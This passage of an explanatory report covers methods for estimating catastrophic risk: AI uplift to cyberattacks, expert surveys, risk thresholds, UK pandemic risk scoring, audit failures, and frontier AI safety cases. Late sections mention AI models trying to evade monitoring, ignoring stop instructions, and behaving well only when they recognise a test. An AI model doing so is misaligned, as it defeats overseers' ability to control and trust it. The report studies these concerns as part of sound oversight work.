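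The researchers had to get those last estimates from people. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to work on one scenario, ransomware against small and medium-sized businesses. Each expert had to provide about 50 sets of figures, each with a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence in that range. The experts discussed their answers in a workshop and then revised them. Because this process can take weeks or months, the team used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate five experts for the other eight scenarios. A computer then drew values from the estimates many times to produce a range for total damage.

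The AI available in October 2025 raised the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all for amateur phishing. An AI that could reliably do all the test tasks would raise it considerably further. Models have improved so much since October 2025 that this second result is probably now the better guide.

In the other two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large companies, the expected damage fell. The explanation given with the simulated experts' estimates was that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. But Murray and colleagues noticed that the ranges also tended to be narrower and more symmetrical than those in the no-AI baseline. Removing the long upper tail lowers the average, so AI looked safer partly because Claude's estimates left out the worst cases.

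The human experts expected AI to increase the total risk from ransomware far more than the experts Claude simulated did, in some comparisons by more than ten times as much. Claude's estimates of the chance of success were within 6% of the humans' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, were up to 70% lower. Unlike probabilities, these quantities have no fixed upper limit, and they determine how bad a disaster could be. The humans' results were also so skewed that over three quarters of the simulated outcomes fell below the average, and their tails got heavier as the imagined AI became more capable.

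Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions. The models leave out improvements in defence and assume that attackers can get past an AI's safeguards. The figures are useful for finding where experts disagree, since two people who both call a risk "high" may not notice that one expects ten times as many attackers as the other.

The method works especially poorly for attacks that nobody has tried. If no amateurs currently attack uranium-processing plants, the baseline number of attackers is zero, and any multiple of zero is zero, so the researchers would have to make up an absolute number instead. They also say that entirely new kinds of AI-enabled attack would need a different approach, which is a serious gap for anyone interested in unprecedented catastrophes.

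### Borrowing from nuclear engineers

The nuclear industry estimates the risk of rare accidents through probabilistic risk assessment, which *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces to the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975. Analysts worked backwards from an accident to the combinations of faults that could cause it, and forwards from a first fault to everything that might follow. They gave each branch a probability and combined the probabilities. This works if engineers can list most of the ways a reactor might fail, but AI developers can't do the same for a general-purpose model.

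Wisakanto and colleagues have adapted the method. Assessors work through an AI system's capabilities, knowledge, tools and access, and the parts of society it could affect. They trace possible routes from the system to a harm and from the harm back to the system. This should help them find dangers they would miss if they started from well-known scenarios.

They then put likelihood and severity into broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, and write down their assumptions. For example, they might judge that an event has between a 1 in 10,000 and a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, and would kill between 10,000 and 100,000 people. The expected toll is then between 1 and 100 deaths a year. This resembles a risk matrix, but the bands have units. Readers can see that the answer is uncertain by a factor of a hundred, although the bands don't make the underlying guesses any better.

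The European code of practice asks developers to use "state of the art" risk modelling, but Jackson and colleagues, drawing on a workshop with 22 experts, found no consensus on what that is. Jackson's co-authors include Murray and Wisakanto, so some of the people building these models also think the field is immature.

### Asking 272 experts

Another approach is to ask experts for the probability directly. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a project led from MIT and the University of Queensland, did this with a Delphi study. In this method, experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own answers.

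The panel had 272 experts from 37 countries, of whom 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. They included academics, policy advisers and technologists, and nine worked at frontier AI companies. The survey covered 24 areas of risk, from discrimination to weapons, and each expert rated only the areas they knew about. For each area, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, based on how likely they thought each level was over the next five years.

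The top level, "catastrophic", included more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or an equivalent harm that is harder to count, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide. If governments and companies introduced no new safeguards specific to AI, the experts gave 18 of the 24 areas at least a 10% chance of a catastrophe. These are the five areas with the highest average severity:

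| Area of risk | Average chance of catastrophe | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
| Competition to develop AI | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
| False information | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

With practical, cost-effective safeguards, the first two fell to 12% and competition to 7%. Five areas were still above 10%, and none of the 24 was below 5%.

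These numbers are alarming, but the intervals in the table show only how precisely the study measured the panel's average. Individual experts disagreed much more than the intervals suggest, and Saeri and colleagues report that the experts diverged sharply on how likely the catastrophic level was. Some averages also rest on few people, since the number of experts qualified to rate an area ranged from 34 to 163.

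The definition of catastrophe is also very broad. At $10 million per life, a round figure close to what US agencies use in cost-benefit analysis, a million deaths would equal a $10 trillion loss, a hundred times the study's financial threshold. Much of the 21% for weapons and cyberattacks could therefore come from expensive hacking, so it should not be read as the chance of a million deaths.

No one can combine the areas' probabilities into an overall figure either. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% if they were independent, but only 10% if they all described the same event. The study's areas overlap a good deal. For example, an AI that helped someone make a biological weapon could count under both of the top two. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask about the combined probability, and they warn readers not to infer it.

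The panel may also be unusually worried. Its members specialise in AI risk, and some volunteered through a public form. Domain experts often give extreme outcomes a higher probability than forecasters with good track records do. Forecasting tournaments have produced figures of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, but for much worse catastrophes, so part of the gap comes from the definition. One tournament set the threshold at 800 million deaths. The researchers say their results are within an order of magnitude of those on forecasting platforms, which is somewhat reassuring, although 20% and 2% are also an order of magnitude apart.

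### Should a poor estimate influence a decision?

Koessler and colleagues think developers should decide how much risk is too much even though they can't yet measure it well. They call this limit a risk threshold and would use it mainly to help set capability thresholds.

Suppose a company decides that a new model may add at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a biological attack that kills over 1,000 people. It thinks five groups will try each year, and that unrestricted access to the model would raise each group's chance of success by 1 in 1,000. The added risk is about 5 in 1,000 per year, which is 50 times the limit. The model's ability in biology is therefore high enough to require safeguards, which would have to remove 98% of the added risk. If there were 50 groups instead of five, the safeguards would have to remove 99.8%.

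The company may have little idea whether there are five groups or 50, so Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform decisions without dictating them. If an estimate exceeds the threshold, the company might have to tell its board or a regulator, or pay for more outside testing. Capability thresholds would remain the main trigger for action. Risk thresholds could have more influence if the estimates improve.

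Like a capability threshold, a risk threshold commits the company in advance. It also lets the company treat cyberattacks and biological weapons consistently, because the harm from both can be measured in deaths or dollars. If the threshold limits total risk, the company gains nothing by splitting one danger into many small ones. US regulators used to set separate limits for debris, toxic gas and blast from rocket launches, at 30 in a million each. They replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three, which is roughly the sum of the old limits.

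A fixed limit gives a company a reason to produce a low estimate. Koessler and colleagues suggest having a different person assess each step of an attack, preferably including some people from outside the company, so that nobody can easily steer the final estimate.

Advocates of precaution would rather not depend on a probability estimate. If a harm would be irreversible and nobody knows its probability, they argue, the developer should have to show that the model is safe before going ahead. Jackson and colleagues describe a related tradition of "red lines", which draws on the bans on chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines. Governments judged these weapons intolerable and prohibited them instead of trying to manage the risk.

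A red line is simple to apply, but someone has to decide where to draw it. Almost any powerful technology could conceivably cause a disaster, and banning a model would give up its benefits, such as medicines it might have helped to discover. Koessler and colleagues warn that companies may set their capability thresholds too strictly if they consider only whether a harm is possible. It is easier to defend a narrow red line, such as a ban on releasing a model that could guide a novice through every step of making a pandemic virus.

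Other people accept numerical probabilities but don't trust a single estimate. They would take a range and see whether the decision changes within it. If a safeguard is worth its price whether the probability of catastrophe is 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000, nobody needs to settle which figure is right. Scenario planners, like the banks that test themselves against severe but plausible disruptions, use likelihood only to choose the scenarios.

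A defender of expected value would reply that a company that refuses to state a probability still acts on one. Suppose a company turns down a $50 million safeguard that would halve the chance of a $100 billion disaster. If it cares about the whole loss, it is acting as though that chance were below 1 in 1,000, because at any higher probability the safeguard would be worth buying. Nobody else can examine that judgement, because the company hasn't stated it. Koessler and colleagues similarly say that companies already decide implicitly how much risk is acceptable each time they develop or deploy a model.

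This is a good argument for writing the number down, but it doesn't show that the number is reliable. The company might also have refused because other people would bear most of the $100 billion loss. Heavy tails are a further problem because they make expected value depend most on the part of the distribution that people understand least. In the table of invented incidents, changing α from 1 to 0.5 would justify spending over 7,000 times as much on prevention.

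Rough estimates are still useful when even large errors in them wouldn't change the decision. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the Delphi study, says that most established frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. That is about 2% a year. Koessler and colleagues cite a British limit for transporting dangerous substances, which treats a 1 in 10,000 annual chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people as unacceptable. If the experts' estimate were 100 times too high, the true figure would be about 2 in 10,000, still double that limit. The comparison isn't exact, because the Delphi definition includes purely financial losses, but the margin is very large.

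A very low estimate is much less robust. If a company calculates that the chance of losing control of its model is one in a million, even a small chance that its argument is wrong can be much larger than the calculated risk. So with current methods, a rough number can more easily show that a risk is too high than that it is low enough.

### Which estimates are improving?

Estimates for ordinary cybercrime are the most likely to be useful. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) notes that experts can draw on decades of incident data, including breach reports and databases of software flaws. Attacks happen every day, so researchers can make a prediction and check it a year later. But the data has large gaps, because criminals rarely publish their failures and companies often hide breaches to protect their reputations. It also contains few examples of the worst attacks, such as shutting down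 a country's power for weeks.

The risk from biological weapons is harder to estimate because there is no comparable database and panels have to reason about attacks that have never occurred. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* recommends including specialists in biological weapons and in defences against them, as well as general biosecurity experts. Researchers can measure parts of the problem, for instance by comparing how well novices perform laboratory tasks with and without an AI model. Governments have some intelligence about how many groups might attempt an attack, while companies know more about what their models can do, as Koessler and colleagues point out. Sharing that information could improve the estimates without any scientific breakthrough.

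Estimates for loss of control still rest mainly on judgement. Misalignment was among the areas where the Delphi panel disagreed most, and Saeri and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the lack of past cases. Developers can collect evidence, such as how often a model tries to evade monitoring or ignores an instruction to stop. But to turn those counts into a probability of catastrophe, somebody has to judge whether a more capable model would behave the same way and how many attempts the monitors missed.

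## What happened when the UK government scored rare disasters?

The UK government has rated national disasters by likelihood and impact since 2005, so its long record shows how well the method works for catastrophes. Before Covid-19, officials rated an influenza pandemic among the country's most serious risks, but they expected an outbreak of any other new disease to kill only a few hundred people.

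### How the National Risk Register works

The full assessment, the National Security Risk Assessment, is classified, but the government has published a shorter version, the National Risk Register, since 2008. The current edition came out in July 2026 and has 95 entries, according to the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026).

The government department responsible for each risk begins by choosing a reasonable worst-case scenario. The guide defines this as the worst plausible version of a risk, once planners have excluded highly unlikely extremes. For river flooding, the scenario is a two-week flood in a large urban area that cuts off electricity and telecommunications for several weeks. *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021), a House of Lords committee report, calls the choice a subjective judgement, somewhere between the most likely outcome and the worst possible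 one.

The government made every department do this because it sensibly wanted to avoid comparing the best case for some risks with the worst case for others. This explanation comes from official guidance released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), a public inquiry with legal powers to obtain documents.

The department then estimates the chance that the scenario will happen at least once within five years for accidents and natural hazards, or within two years for malicious acts. It also scores the impact on seven dimensions: human welfare, essential services, the economy, the environment, security, public behaviour and international relations. It combines these scores into a single impact score, and outside experts challenge the results.

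| Score | Likelihood | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% | 1–8 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 9–40 | Tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | 41–200 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | 201–1,000 | Billions |
| 5 | Above 25% | More than 1,000 | Tens of billions |

The likelihood limits are from the 2026 guide. The limits for deaths and cost are examples from the UK government's *National Risk Register 2025* (2025).

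This is better than an ordinary risk matrix in some ways. The likelihood categories have real units, with each about five times as likely as the one before, and the government plots the two scores on a grid instead of multiplying them. But range compression is just as bad. An accident that killed 1,001 people and a pandemic that killed 800,000 would both get the top score for deaths.

The two time periods also make attacks look less likely than equally frequent accidents, because both kinds of risk appear on one grid. A terrorist attack with a 4% chance over two years scores 3 for likelihood. If the threat stayed constant, its chance over five years would be about 10%, and a flood with a 10% chance over five years scores 4. The government has a fair reason for using the shorter period for attacks, since malicious threats change quickly.

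### How officials rated pandemics before 2020

The pre-2020 assessments had two main scenarios for infectious disease in humans: an influenza pandemic and an "emerging infectious disease" other than influenza. In *Module 1 report*, the Covid-19 Inquiry's first report, Hallett (2024) compares the death tolls officials assumed for each.

| Assessment | Influenza pandemic | Emerging infectious disease |
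|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 | 200 |
| 2016 | 750,000 | 101–1,000 |
| 2019 | 820,000 | 200 |

The 2017 public register gave an even lower figure for emerging diseases: up to 100 deaths. Lord Arbuthnot, the chair of the Lords committee, told the House of Lords (2023) that Covid-19 had killed some 211,000 people in the UK by January 2023. That is about a thousand times the 2019 figure.

The 200 came from the SARS outbreak of 2002–03, which was caused by another coronavirus. In 2013, an expert committee advised the Department of Health that an outbreak on this scale was likely, but warned that it could not estimate the likelihood or impact of anything beyond that. The department still based its scenario on SARS alone. SARS hadn't spread easily enough to cause a pandemic, so anyone who planned from this row would assume that the next new disease wouldn't either.

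Officials also made different assumptions about controls in the two rows. For influenza, they assumed no countermeasures because they thought the effect was too hard to predict. For the 2019 figure for emerging diseases, they assumed that basic contact tracing would bring the outbreak under control. In ordinary risk register terms, 820,000 was the risk before controls and 200 was the residual risk, yet officials rated them side by side. Nobody worked out what would happen if a new coronavirus spread too fast for the contact tracers.

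Even the existing plans were weaker than they looked. The government had a national influenza strategy from 2011, but Hallett says it virtually abandoned the strategy when Covid-19 arrived. Risk assessments between 2008 and 2019 repeatedly referred to a national contingency plan for SARS. Hallett is not satisfied that this plan ever existed. The Inquiry asked for it but never received it, and found only interim plans by individual health agencies.

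A score can also mislead by combining the chance of any disaster of a given type with the toll of an exceptionally bad one. In a briefing, officials told Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in 2018, that an influenza pandemic had a 3% chance of happening each year and that the reasonable worst case was 750,000 deaths. The 3% was based on three pandemics in the 20th century, the worst of which, in 1918–19, killed roughly 228,000 people in Britain.

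Multiplying the two gives 22,500 expected deaths a year. But if only one pandemic in ten is that bad, and the other nine kill 30,000 people each, the expected toll is about 3,100 a year, roughly a seventh as many. Departments avoid this mistake if they follow the register's method, which requires them to estimate the likelihood of the specific scenario they have described. The mistake is still easy to make when someone condenses a row into two numbers for a busy minister.

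### What the Covid-19 Inquiry found

Hallett concludes that officials relied too heavily on a single pandemic scenario, influenza. They assumed it would represent all pandemics well enough, so they gave little thought to the different equipment and skills another disease might require. She rejects the argument that Covid-19 was a "black swan", an event too far outside experience for anyone to foresee. Two other coronavirus diseases, SARS and MERS, had appeared within the previous two decades, so a coronavirus pandemic was foreseeable.

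Katharine Hammond ran the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, the Cabinet Office unit responsible for the assessment. She told the Inquiry that it wasn't reasonable to plan for everything. Her unit did not have the staff to develop many pandemic scenarios, and it aimed to build capabilities it could adapt quickly. This is a reasonable defence of leaving out exotic possibilities, but a weaker defence of leaving out a coronavirus pandemic, which one extra scenario would have covered.

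Hallett's second criticism is that officials planned to cope with mass illness instead of preventing it. The influenza scenario assumed that half the population would fall ill, so planners concentrated on hospital capacity and dealing with the dead. Mark Walport, then the government's chief scientific adviser, had told the prime minister in 2013 that officials used the risk assessment well for handling emergencies and clearing up afterwards, but only inconsistently for prevention. He raised the problem twice more in 2014. Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, only "half" agreed with the criticism, because a government also needs a plan for when prevention fails.

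The 2019 influenza scenario had only a short section on vulnerable people, and the system as a whole covered little beyond age and existing illness. In the pandemic itself, people in deprived areas and from some ethnic minorities were significantly more likely to die. A national death toll can't show these differences, even when it is adjusted for local population. Scotland's own risk assessment, published in 2018, largely replaced the UK population figures with Scottish ones.

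Officials also neglected the harm that the response might do. In 2022, a government board noted that lockdown was partly responsible for a 25% fall in GDP between February and April 2020, and that the assessments still didn't fully cover the risks of such measures. Hallett's remaining criticism is that officials did not connect the ratings to the country's ability to respond. Large-scale testing and contact tracing would have reduced the impact of a pandemic, so the rating should have reflected whether the country had that capacity.

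### The Lords and the engineers

The Lords committee reached similar conclusions in 2021, after seeing a confidential version of the assessment. It found that the method was biased against low-likelihood, high-impact risks, and that scoring likelihood and impact could create false confidence about which risks ranked highest. It wanted the government to put less effort into forecasting individual disasters and more into general resilience. It also objected to the secrecy, which kept useful information from local emergency planners and businesses.

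In the same year, the Royal Academy of Engineering, a professional body, completed the first external review of the classified assessment. Hallett quotes its main recommendations, which were to use a range of scenarios for each risk, study how risks affect one another, and let impact and preparedness drive decisions. The Academy advised that likelihood "should not be the main driver for prioritisation" because officials often can't assess it with much confidence. Hallett agrees, and Oliver Letwin, a former minister, and scientific advisers including Walport also told the Inquiry that focusing on likelihood was a mistake.

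Officials had even used likelihood to decide which disasters to consider at all. In 2014 and 2016, they excluded any scenario with less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of happening within five years, or about 1 in 100,000 a year. A disaster just below that limit would have been excluded even if it would kill everyone in the UK, some 67 million people. Its expected toll would be nearly 670 deaths a year, more than the 2019 emerging-disease scenario would have caused if it had happened every year.

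### What the government changed

For the 2023 register, the Cabinet Office lengthened the period over which it assesses the likelihood of accidents and natural hazards from two years to five, which changes some scores. A disaster with a 2% chance each year has about a 4% chance over two years, which is a 3 on the current scale, and almost a 10% chance over five, which is a 4.

It also replaced the influenza scenario with a broader one for any respiratory pandemic, including one caused by an unknown pathogen. The Cabinet Office's scenario lasts at least nine months, and 2.5% of cases are fatal. The 2026 guide assumes that up to half the population has symptoms, which implies roughly 850,000 deaths. The guide rates the scenario's impact as catastrophic and its likelihood as 5–25%.

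This fixes the most obvious gap. However, the 2023 scenario still describes an unmitigated pandemic, which is a useful starting point only if planners also estimate how much each countermeasure would reduce the toll. The register has more than one scenario for some risks, such as separate entries for coastal, river and surface-water flooding, but still only one for most. In 2024 Hallett thought the reforms were unfinished, particularly on risks that trigger one another. The UK government replied in January 2025 that it had strengthened the assessment and brought in more external challenge.

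The likelihood of a pandemic remains hard to estimate. The UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA) uses a similar method in its *Health Security Risk Assessment* (2025). GB News' *Pandemic odds top 25% as UKHSA flags respiratory infections as biggest threat* reports that the agency puts the chance of an influenza or coronavirus pandemic above 25% over five years. That is one category higher than in the national register. The agency may be scoring a milder pandemic, since milder ones are more common, but readers couldn't tell from the scores alone.

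The UK government now assesses "chronic" risks, which do their damage gradually, in a separate document. Its *Chronic risks analysis*, published in July 2025, covers 26 of them, including AI. According to the 2025 register, estimates of probability and impact are less effective for such long-running problems, so officials use methods for thinking about possible futures instead.

AI otherwise appears mainly as something that makes other risks worse. The 2026 guide says it can automate cyberattacks and make them faster and easier to launch, and departments now have to show how AI and other chronic risks affect the emergencies they are responsible for. But an AI catastrophe is not among the 89 risks in the 2025 register or the most significant risks listed in the 2026 guide.

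An AI-assisted biological attack could fit under the existing entries for biological weapons. Sudden loss of control of an AI system is harder to place, because it isn't gradual and has no emergency entry of its own. It may be in the classified assessment, since the government doesn't publish some of the most sensitive risks.

### Was the score to blame?

There is a good case that the scoring worked and the government failed to act on it. Pandemic influenza had been in the highest tier of national security risks since 2010, so a higher score would have made no difference. In 2016, a large government exercise called Cygnus simulated an influenza pandemic and found that the country's plans were not sufficient for a severe one. A participant told the Lords committee that there was a "lack of will" to act on the findings while the government was occupied with the EU referendum and Brexit. The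 Civil Contingencies Secretariat also had no power to audit departments' plans.

This is convincing for influenza but not for emerging diseases, where the impact figure was wrong by a factor of a thousand. Even there, a higher number might not have been enough. Influenza had an enormous death toll in the assessment, and officials responded by planning how to cope with the deaths. They lacked a description of a coronavirus that had escaped containment, which would have raised the question of how to test and trace millions of people.

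Covid-19 is also weaker evidence of a bias against unlikely events than it first appears. In the 2017 register, influenza pandemics and emerging diseases both scored 4 out of 5 for likelihood, so low likelihood scores didn't push either down the list. Judgments about likelihood probably did harm earlier, when officials decided which version of a new disease was plausible enough to describe, and may have done more in early 2020. Mark Sedwill, then cabinet secretary, told the Inquiry that the government was slow to act partly because it focused too much on how likely the worst case was, according to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning*.

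If the scenario was the problem, a register of rare events needs several scenarios for its worst risks, including one in which the usual controls fail. Each should state which controls it assumes. Hammond's point about staff time still applies, because three scenarios for each of 95 entries would mean writing and reviewing 285, but a government could limit the extra work to the risks with the highest impact. A frontier developer has fewer risks, so it has less excuse for relying on a single scenario. If it based its loss-of-control scenario on the worst AI incident so far, it would repeat what the Department of Health did with SARS.

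If preparation was the problem, the register needs evidence that each control exists and works, and somebody with the authority to check. Asking to see the SARS plan would have revealed that it was missing.

Planning for effects regardless of their cause reduces the need to write more scenarios, but it can become too vague. In 2019, the Welsh Government's corporate risk register used the term "disruption event" for every kind of civil emergency and didn't specifically address pandemic influenza. Andrew Goodall, the government's most senior official, later accepted that the entries were too general and had probably given false reassurance.

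Putting impact first doesn't guarantee a good rating either. The figure of 200 deaths was an error about impact, and the rating for a failure of the drinking water supply seems to have been another. The 2025 register put such a failure in the lowest impact category, but it is now in the highest, in the same cell as a pandemic. The government attributes the change to further analysis, which found much more serious effects on essential services than it had expected.

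## Why have audits missed risks that were already on paper?

Auditors can miss a danger even when they have seen the evidence for it. Official investigators have documented this for a military aircraft, a dam, a payments company and two banks. A more accurate risk score would have helped in few of these cases, because the larger problem was how people treated the evidence. Outsiders now check some of the risk reports from frontier developers, and they face several of the same problems.

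### The Nimrod safety case

A safety case is an argument that a system is acceptably safe. It starts with a broad claim, such as "fire will not destroy this aircraft", splits it into narrower claims about fuel, heat and fire extinguishers, and supports each with inspections or test results. Britain has required them for offshore oil platforms since the early 1990s, after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. The method suits unusual machines, for which a general list of safety rules could easily miss something.

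On 2 September 2006, the RAF surveillance aircraft Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in mid-air, when leaking fuel ignited on an exposed hot pipe. All 14 people on board died. It was Britain's largest loss of service personnel in one incident since the Falklands War (Haddon-Cave, 2017, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*).

The Nimrod already had a safety case, written by BAE Systems with a Ministry of Defence project team. The defence company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. The work took almost four years, ending in March 2005, and cost over £400,000, according to the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, then a barrister, to investigate, and his report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish".

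BAE had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", and the fire hazard that later destroyed XV230 was one of them. At the handover meetings, BAE gave the misleading impression that it had finished the job. QinetiQ supported the safety case without reading BAE's reports. The project team then rated the fire hazard "Tolerable".

Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. People who already believe a system is safe tend to treat the argument for its safety as paperwork and are slow to notice warnings. In November 2004, a hot-air duct burst on another Nimrod. *The folly of 'paper safety'*, an account of the review by the consultancy Risktec, calls earlier incidents of this kind a missed "wake up call".

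A higher rating for the fire hazard might have saved XV230, but someone would have had to inspect the pipes to arrive at that rating. The rating of "tolerable" presumably meant that a fire was very unlikely, since nobody could have thought it harmless. The crew could not fight a fire in that part of the aircraft, so a planner who started from the impact would have had good reason to look there, whatever the likelihood rating.

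### Brumadinho's certifier

On 25 January 2019, a dam holding waste from an iron mine near Brumadinho, Brazil, collapsed and killed 270 people. The German certification company TÜV SÜD had declared the dam stable the year before, although its engineers knew the margin was thin. They had calculated that the dam's factor of safety (its strength divided by the load on it) was 1.09. Experts advising the mine's owner, Vale, had recommended at least 1.3.

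TÜV SÜD's engineers accepted a lower minimum of 1.05. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued Vale in 2022, alleging that it had misled investors and had turned to TÜV SÜD after an earlier consultancy found the margin too low. In a May 2018 email that Brazilian investigators obtained, a TÜV SÜD engineer predicted that Vale would ask whether his team would sign even if the dam didn't pass. Prosecutors charged 16 people and both companies in January 2020. TÜV SÜD denies responsibility for the collapse, and Vale paid $55.9 million to settle the SEC's case.

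The score of 1.09 was usable. A more precise figure, such as 1.07 or 1.12, would have changed nothing as long as the certifier depended on fees from the company that wanted the certificate.

### Wirecard's missing cash

On 18 June 2020, the German payments company Wirecard announced that its auditor, EY, could not confirm €1.9 billion of its cash. EY had approved the company's accounts for about a decade. On 22 June, Wirecard conceded that the money probably didn't exist, and it filed for insolvency later that week.

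The cash was supposedly in accounts that trustees held for Wirecard, first in Singapore and later in the Philippines. An auditor would normally ask the bank for the balance. The Financial Times reported that for three years EY relied instead on documents and screenshots from the trustee and Wirecard. When EY finally contacted the two Philippine banks, they said the documents were false.

This was, as EY pointed out, an elaborate fraud involving several parties around the world, but fraud is one of the main reasons for auditors to ask the bank directly. Germany's audit regulator concluded in 2023 that EY had breached its professional duties in its audits for 2016 to 2018. It fined the firm €500,000 and barred it from taking on new audits of public-interest companies for two years.

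No risk rating could have corrected for Wirecard's false cash balance, because an analyst scoring the company's chance of running out of money would have counted €1.9 billion that did not exist.

### Silicon Valley Bank's open findings

Silicon Valley Bank failed on 10 March 2023, the day after its customers withdrew $42 billion. It had put much of their money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. In a review published that April, Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, reported that the bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as its peers. Supervisors had identified weaknesses but had not made the bank fix them quickly enough.

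SVB's own model had also estimated that rising interest rates would reduce the bank's value by more than its internal limit allowed. In April 2022, SVB responded by assuming that its customers would leave their deposits in place for longer.

A simplified example with invented figures shows why that helped. Suppose a bank has $100 billion in bonds that take an average of six years to pay out. If interest rates rise by two percentage points, the bonds lose about $12 billion in value. But the bank also has $100 billion in deposits on which it pays the old, low rate. If the bank assumes customers will leave the money there for two years, this cheap funding is worth about $4 billion, and the net loss is $8 billion. If it assumes four years, the funding is worth $8 billion and the net loss falls to $4 billion, even though the bonds and the customers haven't changed.

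Barr found that SVB had little evidence for its new assumption. The bank's earlier score was more worrying, and the bank discarded it. SVB had no one who would insist on changing the bonds, rather than the model, when it breached the limit.

### TSB's untested readiness

Over a weekend in April 2018, the British bank TSB moved the records of about 5.2 million customers to a new computer platform. SABIS, a technology company owned by TSB's Spanish parent, had built the platform. The data transferred successfully, but the platform did not work properly, and TSB did not return to normal operations until December. In 2022 the FCA and the PRA fined the bank £48.65 million, and it paid customers £32.7 million in redress.

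SABIS had confirmed in writing to TSB's board that it was ready. The law firm Slaughter and May, which reviewed the failure for the board in 2019, found that much of the confirmation described what SABIS expected to be true by the date of the move. The platform ran from two data centres, but testers had tried it under heavy load at only one. The PRA later fined TSB's former chief information officer £81,620, partly because he hadn't made sure that the bank got adequate assurance from SABIS.

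Everyone at TSB knew that the migration was a major risk, so the board would have learned little from a higher risk score and much more from a realistic test at both data centres.

### Do audits make anything safer?

All five cases come from investigations of disasters, so they are good evidence of how audits fail but poor evidence of how often. They also make audits look worse than they are. If an auditor finds a leaking pipe and the owner replaces it, there is no fire and no public inquiry. Investigators also know the outcome, which makes SVB's 31 open findings look damning. Its peers had roughly ten each, and most of those banks are still in business.

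Experimental evidence from the Indian state of Gujarat is more informative. Highly polluting factories there had to hire private auditors, whom they chose and paid themselves. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment on 473 of these factories. For about half of them, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories then polluted less. The researchers changed several things at once, so it isn't clear which mattered most, but the result suggests that the Brumadinho problem is common and that better incentives can reduce it.

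*Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 workplaces that California's workplace safety regulator had picked at random for inspection with 409 similar ones that it hadn't inspected. Injuries fell by 9.4% at the inspected workplaces relative to the others.

Both studies measured harms that happen often. Nobody could run the same experiment on AI catastrophes, because there are only a few frontier developers and no catastrophes to count. California's inspectors could also impose fines, a power that outside evaluators of AI models don't have.

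### Safety cases for AI models

Frontier developers are adopting safety cases despite the Nimrod's example. Google DeepMind was already using them when OpenAI issued guidelines on them in September 2026, and Anthropic's eight claims about misalignment work in much the same way.

The Nimrod's safety case went wrong largely because the people who wrote it expected to find that the aircraft was safe. All three companies could make the same mistake. A developer has a stronger reason to expect good news, since it usually writes the argument for a model on which it has already spent a great deal of money. Haddon-Cave made 90 recommendations, according to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. One was to rename safety cases "risk cases" and keep them short, so that their writers would look for dangers and other people would read them.

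One of Anthropic's four arguments against widespread, unnoticed misalignment is its experience with earlier models. That experience is real evidence, but the argument resembles the one based on the Nimrod's 30 years of flying, and it is weaker than that one because each new model may differ a lot from the last. Anthropic acknowledges in its list of limitations that relevant abilities and tendencies could change suddenly as models grow.

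Anthropic also lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. A model that behaves well because it has recognised a test provides evidence rather like Wirecard's bank documents, which came from the party under examination. Anthropic also had its own model, Claude, review the misalignment assessment. Claude can catch mistakes, but it is hardly an independent reviewer on this subject.

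### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk assessments and has tended to accept the conclusions while doubting the arguments. In October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes guessed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic was right to call the risk from its models low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training.

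They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

This "low" rating is much less reassuring than it first appears. Like Anthropic's low rating for automated research, it could become outdated as soon as a more capable model arrives, whereas some of the safety from good safeguards might carry over to the next model.

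The review also had limits, which METR disclosed. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. They could find holes in the argument but couldn't check the evidence at its source, as EY should have done with Wirecard's banks. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but it made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

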